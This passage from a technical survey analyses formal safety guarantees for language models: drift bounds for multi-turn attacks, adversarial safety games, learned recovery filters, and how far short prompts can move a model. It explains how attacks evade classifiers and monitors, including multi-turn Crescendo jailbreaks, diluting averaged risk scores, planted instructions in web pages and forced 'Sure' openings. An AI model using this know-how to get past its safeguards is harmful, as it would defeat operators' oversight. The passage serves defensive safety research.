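Multi-turn attacks also raise the question of how small disturbances add up. Let e be how far the conversation has moved from where it should be, let δ be the most that one message can add, and let λ be the share of e that survives from one turn to the next. Then

e(next) ≤ λ · e(present) + δ

If λ is less than 1, the deviation in a conversation that starts at e = 0 never exceeds δ/(1 − λ). This is the same bound as for jumps at every step, with λ in place of 1 − a. Suppose the margin is 0.6 and each message can use up at most δ = 0.05 of it. With λ = 0.8, the deviation stays below 0.25, so the conversation stays safe however long it runs. With λ = 0.95, the limit is 1.0, and an attacker can exhaust the margin in 18 turns. With λ = 1, earlier deviations don't fade, and the attacker needs only 12 turns. A limit on each message therefore protects a long conversation only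 if something also pulls the conversation back toward e = 0.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, use a recurrence of this kind and argue that such a pull exists. They had models rewrite a passage for eight turns under increasingly contrary style instructions, and had them play customers in simulated conversations with a shop and an airline. They measured deviation as the difference between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The deviation fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. In the customer simulations, reminding the model of its goal at two fixed turns lowered the average deviation by 6 to 12 per cent.

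The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than the evidence that drift levelled off. Dongre and colleagues plotted the turn-to-turn change in deviation against the current deviation and found slopes of −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43 for three models without reminders. In the recurrence, the slope equals λ − 1, so a slope of −1 means that no deviation carries over to the next turn. Independent random fluctuations around a fixed average would produce the same slope. The data therefore don't show what would happen if someone pushed in the same direction at every turn. Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical conversations to future work, and the random term in their model represents chance variation in wording, not an opponent.

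Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) also cast doubt on simple accumulation in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They analysed almost 37,000 turns from conversations in which nine models first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight challenges, such as misleading claims or appeals to expert opinion. They used sentence embeddings to measure the distance between consecutive user messages. An abrupt change sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, while a large total distance over the conversation went with a lower risk. They suggest that models adapt. Selection could also contribute, because a model that has withstood several abrupt changes probably knew the answer well. The study counted wrong answers, not harmful ones, as failures.

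Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now old in *SafeDialBench* and found that moving gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one had little effect. Building up a false argument had a much larger effect, with safety scores falling markedly after the fourth turn. How far the topic shifts seems to matter less than what the earlier turns establish.

Earlier turns can also distort the measurement of safety. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful Crescendo conversations in two versions of Llama 3 8B. They kept the final harmful reply fixed, varied how many of the preceding turns the model saw, and applied a classifier to the hidden states of the reply's tokens. The classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on single exchanges, but it classed fewer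 tokens of the same reply as harmful as they included more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

This is worse for a barrier than a margin that shrinks slowly. If h comes from such a classifier, the early messages can raise h while the conversation approaches the harmful reply. Limiting how much h can fall per turn would not help, because h need not fall. The finding comes from five conversations and concerns the language model's own hidden states, which the filter of Hu and colleagues doesn't use. It is more relevant to methods such as BarrierSteer that learn h from hidden states.

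*Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk scores of separate turns is insufficient by construction. For example, nine harmless turns with a risk of 0 and one turn with a risk of 0.9 average only 0.09, so an attacker can dilute a dangerous message with small talk.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, instead track whether the replies so far, together with the proposed next one, would be enough to enable harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the proposed reply, and tries to intervene at the earliest turn where sending that reply would enable harm. They report that it detects hidden intent substantially better than existing methods while rarely refusing harmless conversations.

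Information of this kind accumulates with λ = 1 because the user keeps every reply, whereas a model's tone or attention to its task may recover after a bad turn. If each reply may reveal at most δ, t replies may reveal up to tδ, so only a limit on the total prevents harm. That limit would have to apply across all of a user's conversations, but the system of Hu and colleagues resets x to 0 at the start of each one, even though the user still has the earlier answers.

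## The user as an opponent in a safety game

Hu, Robey and Liu's filter rates one message at a time, although its theorem requires safety against every reasonable message that could follow. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose looking ahead over the rest of the interaction. They model it as a game in which the AI tries to stay safe and the user tries to cause a failure, a method borrowed from engineers who have used it to keep aircraft from colliding.

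The user need not be malicious. In one example, a child asks for help preparing food from a chatbot, which tells the child to take a bowl. Nothing bad happens at that point, but a few turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot that planned for the worst reaction would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

### The value of the game

The state x is the AI's internal representation of the interaction so far, such as an embedding of the conversation. The control u is the AI's next output. The disturbance d is what the user does next, which may be a message or an action outside the chat, such as a purchase. D(x) is the set of user actions that the designer allows for in state x. The margin ℓ(x) is negative if the AI judges that the user may have come to harm. The value of the game is then

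V(x) = max over AI strategies, min over permitted user strategies, of the lowest margin ever reached

If V(x) is at least 0, the AI has a strategy that avoids failure indefinitely, whatever the user does within D. If V(x) is negative, every AI strategy fails against some user behaviour in D. The states where V is at least 0 therefore form the largest set from which any AI could guarantee safety.

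V also satisfies an equation that covers only one round, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d in D(x), of V(next x) }

So in every state, the AI has some output that keeps V from falling, whichever permitted action comes next. V can therefore serve as the barrier function h in the discrete-time condition, with the set D replacing the bound δ.

The filter that Bajcsy and Fisac build on this has a monitor and a fallback strategy. For each output the ordinary model proposes, the monitor computes the worst value that could follow. The output goes through if that value is positive, and otherwise the fallback strategy replaces it. This amounts to setting a = 1 in the discrete-time condition, so the filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set.

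They prove that if an interaction starts in a safe state and the user stays within D, the interaction stays safe whatever the ordinary model proposes. The fallback doesn't have to be the best one, but the monitor has to predict correctly whether it will work. A weak fallback makes the safe set smaller and the interventions more frequent.

### A game with three states

The safe set can depend on a single message. Suppose a conversation is in one of three states: general (margin 1), delicate (margin 0.4) or harm (margin −1), which is permanent. In each round the AI chooses an open or guarded manner, and the user then asks an ordinary question, presses for more or tries a trick. The table gives the next state.

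| State and manner | Ask | Press | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open | general | delicate | harm |
| General, guarded | general | general | delicate |
| Delicate, open | delicate | harm | harm |
| Delicate, guarded | general | delicate | harm |

If D contains only asking and pressing, the safe set consists of the general and delicate states, with values 1 and 0.4. The filter lets the AI be open in the general state, because the worst outcome is a delicate conversation. In the delicate state, it requires the AI to be guarded.

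If D also includes the trick, both manners can lead to harm in the delicate state, so its value drops to −1. In the general state, an open manner can lead straight to harm, and a guarded manner leads at worst to the delicate state, whose value is now −1. The general state therefore also has a value of −1, although its margin is still 1 and the AI can still avoid harm in the next round. Since both states have negative values, the safe set is empty.

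When the safe set is empty, the filter also cannot guide the AI's choices, because they all have the value −1. A guarded manner then scores the same as an open one, even though a guarded AI would do better against most users.

The result changes if the AI can end the conversation, which moves it to a state with margin 0 that no message can alter. The general and delicate states are then safe again, with value 0, even if the trick is allowed. But the AI can never be open. It has to be guarded in the general state and end the conversation as soon as it becomes delicate.

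### Which moves the user may make

Bajcsy and Fisac call the set D the "predictive action bound". It can range from every action a person could take to a narrower set of normal behaviour, and it depends on the AI's current picture of the interaction. They suggest that a designer might exclude reckless acts, such as knowingly doing something harmful, and that in practice the set could be built by asking a language model for a variety of hypothetical user responses.

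Some exclusion of this kind is necessary if d includes physical acts. A child who has heard the warning may microwave the metal bowl anyway, and no chatbot output can prevent it. If D contained everything people can do, the safe set would be empty for almost any assistant. But a jailbreaker who wants instructions for a weapon also knows the consequences, so a strict reading of the exclusion would remove the attacker from the game.

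If the only harm is in what the AI writes, D can include every possible text without emptying the safe set, because the AI can refuse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender answers, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1, with a refusal scoring 0. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so the equilibrium score is at least 0. If any prompt scored below 0, the attacker, who wants a low score, would switch to it. The defender's answers therefore score at least 0 on every prompt.

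The theorem applies to any prompt, but only at an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach in practice. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on a similar game in which the players take turns, adds that the theorem covers only the average over the defender's random answers. A defender that scores 0.2 on nine answers out of ten and −1 on the other averages 0.08, which satisfies the theorem.

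Refusing isn't always safe, and an assistant that refuses everything is useless. Bajcsy and Fisac remark that if avoiding failure were the only aim, "we could simply not turn it on".

Roboticists have more experience choosing D. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Haimin Hu (2026; not the Hu of the dialogue filter) warns that if the opponent may take any action at any time, the robot can become excessively defensive or learn a safe set much smaller than the true one. He proposes narrowing D as the robot learns about the opponent. In a simulation, the person crossing the road in front of a car may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who may reach 8. Once the estimated probability of one type falls below 0.2, the filter drops that type's movements from D.

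An adversarial opponent in the simulation learned to move so that the car's estimate stayed near fifty-fifty, which kept the car from narrowing the disturbance set D in time. A chatbot that guessed its user's intentions would face the same problem in a worse form, because a user it has classed as harmless can still type anything, whereas a pedestrian cannot run at 8 metres per second whatever the car believes.

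The main argument for the game is that it doesn't require estimating how likely each user action is. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that the filter treats all plausible behaviour alike, so it also protects people who behave unusually. They argue that this makes the predictions harder to use for manipulating users. The game also avoids a problem with stochastic barriers, which average over messages and give little weight to rare ones, even though an attacker can always send them.

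Retrieved text does not get this protection, because the full version of the equation treats anything the AI picks up from the outside world, for example by crawling the web, as an observation and averages over it. Suppose the pharmacy's page is clean 99 times out of 100, which leaves a value of 0.5, and contains the planted line once, which leaves −1. The average is 0.485, so the search looks safe. To defend against planted text, a designer would have to include web pages in D instead of averaging over them.

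The guarantee also covers only failures that the AI recognises, since ℓ is a function of the AI's own representation. The user's text helps form that representation, so a message that disguises a harmful request can keep ℓ positive. The conversation then counts as safe under the theorem.

### A recovery policy learned from text

Bajcsy and Fisac's 2024 paper reports no experiments. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes ReGuard, a filter of this type that they trained with Pandya, Bland and colleagues. ReGuard is a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and one trained copy can guard several other models. The state is an encoding of recent text observations and actions, such as a written description of a car's position and the obstacles around it.

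This version has no opponent. The value is the best worst-moment margin that the AI can achieve by its own choices:

V(x) = max over AI strategies of the lowest margin ever reached

A footnote mentions the worst-case version, which applies when the AI has only imprecise information about the state, but the paper does not use it.

ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator. For each state and action it estimates Q, the lowest margin that will follow if the AI acts as safely as it can from then on. After each trial step, training moves Q towards

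(1 − γ)ℓ(next x) + γ · min{ ℓ(next x), best Q available in the next state }

with γ = 0.99. Since the formula keeps the smaller of the present margin and the future one, a crash ten steps ahead lowers the estimates for all the steps that lead to it. The sign of Q then acts as the monitor, and the action with the highest Q is the fallback. The model treats each token as an action, so its usual token scores become estimates of safety. (For driving, Pandya and colleagues add a term for reaching the goal, because otherwise a car could stay safe without getting anywhere.)

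The tests used three simulations. In the first, the model steers a car past two obstacles. In the second, it has at most five clicks to remove items from a shopping cart and bring the total under $50. In the third, it advises a driver played by another language model, but only when the monitor rates the driver's intended action as unsafe.

| Task | Compared with | Success rate | With ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
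| Steering | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Steering | controller that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 77.3% |
| Shopping cart | same base model, untrained | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Shopping cart | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Advising an ordinary driver | no advice | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advising a stubborn driver | no advice | 26.4% | 41.6% |

The steering results are good for such a small model. The shopping test had only eight starting carts, so the gain over the base model amounts to two carts. In the advice tests, the prompt already gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the model only had to find words to persuade the driver.

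The ability to recover mattered. When Pandya and colleagues paired the car's model with a classifier that could only stop the simulation, the success rate was no higher than with no guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier checked only one step ahead and flagged danger too late.

None of the tests involves an adversary. The obstacles don't move, the car executes its commands exactly, and the text describes the scene accurately. The stubborn driver comes closest, since he does the opposite of what the AI advises unless the advice sounds urgent. But he always follows this rule, and ReGuard's prompt includes it. An opponent in the game would choose the most dangerous reaction.

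The monitor also missed many actions from which ReGuard could not recover, a weakness that matters more against an opponent. In the steering test, it approved 99 per cent of the recoverable actions but caught only 56 per cent of the unrecoverable ones. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. They give no formal guarantee, and the 2024 theorem would not supply one, since it requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed.

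### Calibrating the set from data

If the answer depends on D, it would help to measure D instead of prescribing it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) does this for robots with a method called LUCID. In one task, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may flip or fall, depending on friction that the robot's cameras cannot detect.

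The robot uses a world model, a neural network that turns camera images into a vector and predicts a probability distribution for the next vector after each action. Nobody can say in advance how much friction should disturb such a vector, so the opponent in this game alters the predicted distribution instead. The KL divergence between the altered and original distributions may not exceed a radius r. The altered distribution must also give little probability to vectors that a second network rates as unlike anything in the training data.

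Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows for r. They take n recorded runs that played no part in training. For each run, they compare the prediction at every step with the vector obtained from the next camera images, and keep the largest discrepancy. They sort these n numbers and set r to the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

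where α is the acceptable share of misses. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, as in one of their simulations, r is the 991st smallest number. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest discrepancy is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 possible positions. The chance that it stays within r is therefore at least 991 in 1,001, or 99 per cent. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

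The method requires k to be no larger than n, so the 50 runs used for the egg cannot support a miss rate below about 2 per cent. A miss rate of one in a million would take almost a million runs.

Seo and Bajcsy simulated a small car that drifts unpredictably, which let them compute the true safe set and see what happens if r is wrong.

| Limits on the opponent | Safe states rated unsafe | Unsafe states rated safe |
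|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated radius, no check for unfamiliar vectors | 75.9% | 0.0% |

This is the three-state game on a larger scale, since doubling the radius removes almost three quarters of the safe set. The car failed in 2.1 per cent of test runs with the calibrated limits and in 21.8 per cent with a filter that used the world model's ordinary predictions. On the real robot, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

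The experiments also cast doubt on building D from a language model's suggestions. In a simulated block-pouring task, one filter sampled possible outcomes from the world model and planned for the worst of them. The robot failed 50 per cent of the time with this filter, compared with 54 per cent without a filter and 19 per cent with LUCID. A sample of likely outcomes tends to miss rare bad ones, and a sample of likely user messages probably would too.

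### From eggs to conversations

To apply the same calibration to text, a designer would need a set of recorded conversations and a model that predicts how a conversation's state will change. The predictions and the sorting would work as before. The difficulty is that new conversations must come from the same source as the recorded ones. More precisely, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together does not change their joint probabilities.

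Ordinary users might roughly satisfy this assumption, at least until the filter changes the AI's replies and users begin to respond differently. Attackers don't satisfy it because, as with stochastic barriers, they can look for a conversation in the remaining 1 per cent and repeat it at will. The friction under an egg varies, but not in response to the robot's defences. Even for robots, Seo and Bajcsy warn that the guarantee may weaken when conditions shift away from the calibration data.

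Adding recorded attacks to the calibration data would extend the guarantee to future attacks only if those attacks came from the same mixture of methods. That assumption already failed for the dialogue filter's recorded attacks.

The check for unfamiliar vectors would also mean something different for text. For a robot, an unfamiliar vector usually means that the world model has predicted something physically impossible. Without the check, the filter became so pessimistic that the block-pouring robot never completed its task. In text, however, unfamiliar inputs are possible. The strings that GCG finds look like gibberish, and the check would probably remove them from the game as implausible while an attacker was sending them.

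Software could enforce the limits instead of assuming them, by computing both scores for each incoming message and refusing any message that exceeds either limit. D would then cover every message that got through, whoever wrote it. With α = 0.01 for each limit, at most about 2 per cent of ordinary conversations would include a refusal. Jailbreaks in fluent, familiar prose would still get through, so the solution to the game would have to be good enough to account for them. Seo and Bajcsy solve it only approximately, by training the opponent as another neural network, and they note that a poorly trained opponent may miss bad outcomes. An attacker who searched longer than that network did could find a harmful message within the limits.

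## How far a short prompt can move a model

Software can enforce a length limit on any message or web page, but a limit as loose as 100,000 tokens excludes very little. A much stricter limit of k tokens would work as a disturbance bound if short texts had only small effects on a model.

The reachable set makes this question precise. Let x be the context, and let an outsider add a text d of at most k tokens. Then

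R_k(x) = all outputs that the model produces from x for some such d

Raising k can only enlarge the set R_k(x). If R_k(x) contained no harmful output for any context that can occur, the limit k would guarantee safety. Bhargava and colleagues use this definition and exclude the trivial case in which the outsider writes the output into the context.

### What one attention layer allows

They prove that the number of tokens an outsider adds does limit how much they can change the output of a single attention layer. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens in the context. Let z be this average for the tokens already there, and let g be the sum of their weights before the layer scales all weights to add up to 1. Before this scaling, each new token has a weight of at most e^A, where A depends on the layer's trained parameters and the lengths of the tokens'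 vectors. Each new token also adds a vector of length at most c to the average.

Suppose the outsider wants the layer to produce a particular output. Split z into a part that points along that output and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. The new tokens have to cancel z⊥ completely, and k of them can cancel at most k · e^A · c. The output is therefore out of reach whenever

g · |z⊥| > k · e^A · c

The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, so halving the permitted length halves what the outsider can cancel. The factor e^A matters far more. In a context of 1,000 tokens that each have weight 1, ten new tokens together get at most 7 per cent of the attention if A is 2, but a single new token can get 96 per cent if A is 10.

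The theorem covers a single attention layer. A language model has dozens, with feedforward networks in between, and later layers may amplify a small change in an early one. Bhargava and colleagues relied on experiments for whole models.

### Ten tokens in front of a passage

In one study, researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and picked a target token for each. They then searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, made the target the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, all released in 2023.

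| Target token | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | over 97%, all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considers likeliest | at least 85%, all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46%, Falcon 7B |

The last row is the most relevant to safety, because developers train models to make harmful continuations unlikely. Among the targets that the search reached, how highly the model originally ranked a token hardly affected how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer. A token's low probability in ordinary use therefore provides no safety margin against a prompt chosen to produce it.

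These percentages are lower bounds because a search can miss a prompt that works, so the 54 per cent of failures in the last row may include many reachable tokens. But the task was easy in some respects. Ten tokens made up at least about a quarter of the context, whereas they would be a tiny fraction of a long conversation. The attacker also needed to control only one token, and the model always produced its most likely continuation. Bhargava and colleagues left longer contexts and outputs to later work.

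Soatto and colleagues studied the same question without a limit on length. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent, and they call a bot controllable if a user can bring it to any meaning almost certainly. They conclude that a well-trained bot is controllable given enough time and memory, although its designer can shape how it samples tokens so that it turns away before entering an undesirable region. Bhargava and colleagues object that the analysis covers only meaningful sentences and so leaves out gibberish strings such as those GCG finds.

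### Whether every output has an input

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. If a language model were surjective, an attacker with unlimited skill could obtain any output from it. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) examined the components of modern networks one by one.

| Component | Can it produce every output? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer feedforward network (ReLU or GeLU) | not in general |
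| Ordinary attention | not in general |
| Either of these with pre-layer normalisation | always |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | for almost all weights |

"Not in general" means that the component cannot produce some outputs for a substantial range of weights. "Almost all" allows exceptions, but they are so rare that training would essentially never result in one.

Pre-layer normalisation, which most current language models use, makes the difference. The component first rescales its input x to a limited length, then applies its own function f, and finally adds the result to the original x:

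output = x + f(rescaled x)

The rescaled vector has a limited length, so the second term is never longer than some number M, while x can be any vector. The result is easier to see with a single number instead of a vector. Suppose we want x + 5 sin x to equal 100. The sum is at most 100 at x = 95 and at least 100 at x = 105, so it equals 100 somewhere in between.

For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies

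x = y − f(rescaled x)

The right-hand side has norm at most |y| + M, so it maps a ball of slightly larger radius into itself. Its fixed point is the required input. The argument works for every continuous f, so safety training cannot invalidate it. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a whole transformer.

But the inputs in this theorem are arbitrary vectors. Each word a user types becomes one of a fixed list of vectors, perhaps 65,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the required input will normally lie between them. People who type into a chat window or publish a web page are limited to the vectors on this list, though people who run a model on their own computer can feed it any vectors.

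Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2 by using gradient descent to search for input vectors. They succeeded for all 45 target texts, which included a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article and strings of up to 50 random words. The search took about ten seconds per token. But it used one free input vector for every output token, and they read the outputs at all positions at once instead of having the model generate the text one token at a time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short prompt can produce a long text.

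They also prove a negative result for models that generate output step by step. If each output vector becomes the next input, two successive output vectors cannot be more than a fixed distance apart, so most pairs are unreachable. They call this limitation of their theorem "arguably reassuring".

The existence of an input also doesn't show how hard it is to find. Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that this difficulty protects models in practice, given how many jailbreaks people have found. The attacker also has to know the target output in advance, so someone who makes a model recite dangerous instructions word for word must already have them. But the attacker may need to force only an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model may continue with information that the attacker lacked.

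The proof of the negative result also contains something close to a disturbance bound. Attention adds an average of vectors of limited length, and an average can't be longer than its longest vector, however many tokens there are. The feedforward network also adds a limited amount. Summing these limits over the layers gives a constant C, and a token's final vector is always within C of its starting vector, for text of any length.

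In the pharmacy example, the marker that opens the assistant's turn starts from the same vector whatever the page contains (apart from a position term in some models). Its final vector always stays within a ball of radius C, so the final vectors for two different pages can differ by at most 2C. This bound holds for all text, and an engineer could compute a value for C from the model's weights. But the ball contains every final vector that text can produce at that position, including those that begin a jailbroken answer, so a guarantee that allows for the whole ball can't exclude them.

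### Making a rare behaviour common

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about actual text. It treats a language model as a mixture of two sources, one well-behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small weight w. A prompt changes w as evidence changes a probability, so text that the bad source is more likely to write than the good one increases w.

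The attacker builds the prompt from sentences typical of the bad source. Let b measure how strongly each sentence points to that source, as the average logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two sources. If every sentence adds exactly b, the weight of the bad source after n sentences is

1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w) · e^(−bn))

Suppose w is one in a thousand and b is 1. After seven sentences the bad source has a weight of 52 per cent, and after ten it has 96 per cent. If further training makes w a thousand times smaller, or one in a million, the attacker needs only seven more sentences, 17 in all, to reach 96 per cent. The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* describe this pattern as prompt length growing only with the logarithm of the behaviour's initial rarity.

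Under stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective system prompt and to conversations that limit the length of each user message. The second extension is relevant to token limits because it means an attacker can spread the necessary sentences over several messages. Generating several answers and keeping the best one doesn't guarantee good behaviour either.

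These results depend on assumptions about the mixture. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs a bad part that stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. Each further sentence must therefore add new evidence. If a tenth insult adds almost none to the first nine, b shrinks as the prompt grows. In the published version, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) note that b may decline towards zero as a power of the prompt's length, which weakens the requirement but does not remove it. The theory also assumes that every sentence has a true score from −1 to 1, and it mostly considers one sentence of output at a time, whereas many harmful outputs, such as sets of instructions, take more than one.

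Another weakness is that the prompt in the proof consists of bad sentences. A filter on incoming text might recognise them, and the theorem doesn't cover a system that blocks the prompt before it reaches the model.

The theorem also applies only to models with fixed weights. The conference slides suggest that changing a model's internal activations while it runs, as methods such as BarrierSteer do, might be a remedy. But a steering rule that depends only on the text so far defines a new model with its own w and b. If the new w is still above zero and the other assumptions hold, a long enough prompt exists for the steered model too.

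The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient to move the model, but not necessary, so knowing that ten sentences are enough doesn't show that a token limit of about two sentences is safe. A single sentence that is a thousand times as probable under the bad source as under the good one has about the same effect as seven sentences with b = 1.

### Models that miss simple targets

Prompts can be powerful, yet users often struggle to get a model to do something simple. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It describes a conversation as a dialogue process that starts from some opening text. The user sends a message at each turn, and the model's reply depends on everything so far. A fixed function then measures one property of the reply, such as its length or formality.

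The possible measurements fall into N bins. Since nobody can try every message, Cheng and colleagues draw messages at random from a chosen distribution and record which bins the replies fall into. Bins with a probability below a threshold p don't count. For any other bin, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. Let q be the largest acceptable chance of this happening. Then the number of samples has to satisfy

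m ≥ ln(N/q) / (−ln(1 − p))

and also be at least N. With ten bins and p and q both at 0.05, this gives 104 samples. A hundred bins require only 149. The calculation uses no information about the model, so it works for any model that an experimenter can query. In a check with Gemma 3 4B, about 40 samples were already enough where the formula required 104.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure for many openings and kept only the bins that the model reached from all of them. Their settings required at least 57 openings, and the remaining bins estimate which values the model can reach from at least 90 per cent of openings. The table shows the resulting shares for three small models, which received five worked examples and up to five turns with exact feedback on their errors.

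| Task | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a given formality | not all | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number on request | not all | 100% | not all |

No model controlled every task, and without the worked examples none of the three covered the whole range of formality within five turns. Models also overshot their targets, even when the user stated both the requested value and the value the model had just produced. Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested formality by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random answers. All these models are small by present standards, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late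 2026 would do.

These results differ from those of Bhargava and colleagues mainly because the permitted inputs were different. Bhargava and colleagues used the model's gradients to search through all strings of tokens. Cheng and colleagues used a far smaller set of inputs, plain requests from a template in which only the requested value changed. A reachable set is always relative to a particular set of inputs, and Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't transfer to a different distribution of inputs.

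### Hard to steer, but not safe

A model that is hard to steer isn't necessarily hard to misuse. Full controllability requires that every value be reachable from nearly every opening. Safety requires that no permitted input lead to a harmful output from any opening, which is also the requirement in the safety game between an AI and its user. A model that can't write sentences with an average word length of 7.3 letters isn't fully controllable, but this has no bearing on its safety. A model that gave the same harmful answer to every message would be completely uncontrollable and still unsafe. Jiang and Haghtalab similarly note that the outputs a non-surjective network can't produce may all be harmless.

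The sampling bound also gives much less protection against harm than it seems to. Cheng and colleagues suggest using two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would take too many samples. With p and q at 0.05, the formula requires 72 samples. If all 72 replies are safe, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one reply in twenty is unsafe for messages from the same distribution. Lowering p to one in a million raises the number of samples to about 3.7 million, and the result still doesn't cover attackers, whose messages need not come from that distribution.

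Poor steerability can make a system less safe, because the safety mechanism also has to steer the model. For example, an operator may write a prompt telling a model to ignore instructions in web pages, but a model that follows instructions unreliably may not follow this one. The operator wants the control input u to have a large effect and the disturbance d to have a small one. When both are text in the same context, a general measure of how well the model responds to prompts doesn't separate their effects.

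### Token count as a disturbance bound

The proofs give little evidence about whether a token limit can be small enough to exclude harm. The attention theorem gives a limit for only one layer, and the mixture theorem shows that long prompts can be dangerous but not that short ones are harmless.

For a whole model, the number of possible prompts limits how many different answers they can produce. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to exactly one answer from a given context. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, so they can produce at most that many different answers. There are more than 10^480 strings of 100 tokens, so nearly all of them are out of reach. This limit doesn't make the model safe, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish and an attacker needs only one harmful answer that a prompt can reach.

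Nobody can check that many prompts. For a single context, an operator could try all 65,536 one-token additions, and perhaps, at great expense, the 4.3 billion two-token additions. With three tokens there are 280 trillion. Experiments with longer prompts can show that a limit is too generous, by finding a prompt that does harm, but a failed search doesn't show that the limit is safe. (Certificates for short inserted strings avoid this problem by protecting the verdict of a safety classifier instead of the model's own output.)

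The evidence that ten tokens are already too many comes from 2023 experiments on three models that are now old, using short passages and a single token of output. Developers have since trained models to resist adversarial strings, and ten tokens may have less influence in a context of 100,000. But the results could also be worse today, because Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that training with human feedback makes undesired behaviours easier to distinguish from desired ones, which in their theory shortens the prompt an attacker needs.

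An attacker may need only a plain instruction, such as "Ask the visitor for their card number", rather than an optimised string. That instruction is about as long as "Open from nine to six, closed on Sundays", so a length limit strict enough to keep it out of the pharmacy's page would also keep out the opening hours.

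## Distances between texts and certificates for inserted strings

A distance between texts might work better than a token limit, because it could measure how far incoming text departs from text that someone has already judged. Researchers have measured this distance either by comparing the vectors inside a model or by counting the edits that turn one string into another.

### Limits that hold for every text

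Most language models rescale each token's vector before attention uses it. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that with one common method, RMSNorm, this amounts to placing every vector on a sphere of radius 1. Two points on such a sphere are at most 2 apart, so δ = 2 is a correct disturbance bound for every message and web page, including those that attackers write.

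Like the bound that follows from Jiang and Haghtalab's proof, it is also useless, because a ball of that radius contains every vector that leads to a harmful answer. A somewhat smaller radius hardly helps. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random points on the sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so a ball of radius 1.5 still contains nearly all of the sphere.

Finite contexts give another bound of this kind. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model's input space is finite and therefore bounded. With the 128,256-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^510,800 possible texts. Some finite δ covers them all, but it must be large enough to cover the text with the largest effect on the model, which may well be a jailbreak.

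### How strongly attention reacts

A tighter bound has to come from how strongly the model reacts to a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K for which

distance between outputs ≤ K × distance between inputs

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose a barrier function h had the constant K with respect to the vectors of the incoming text. Then a text at distance r from a harmless reference text could lower h by at most K·r compared with that reference. This would supply the jump size J, which the theorems on impulsive systems leave to the engineer.

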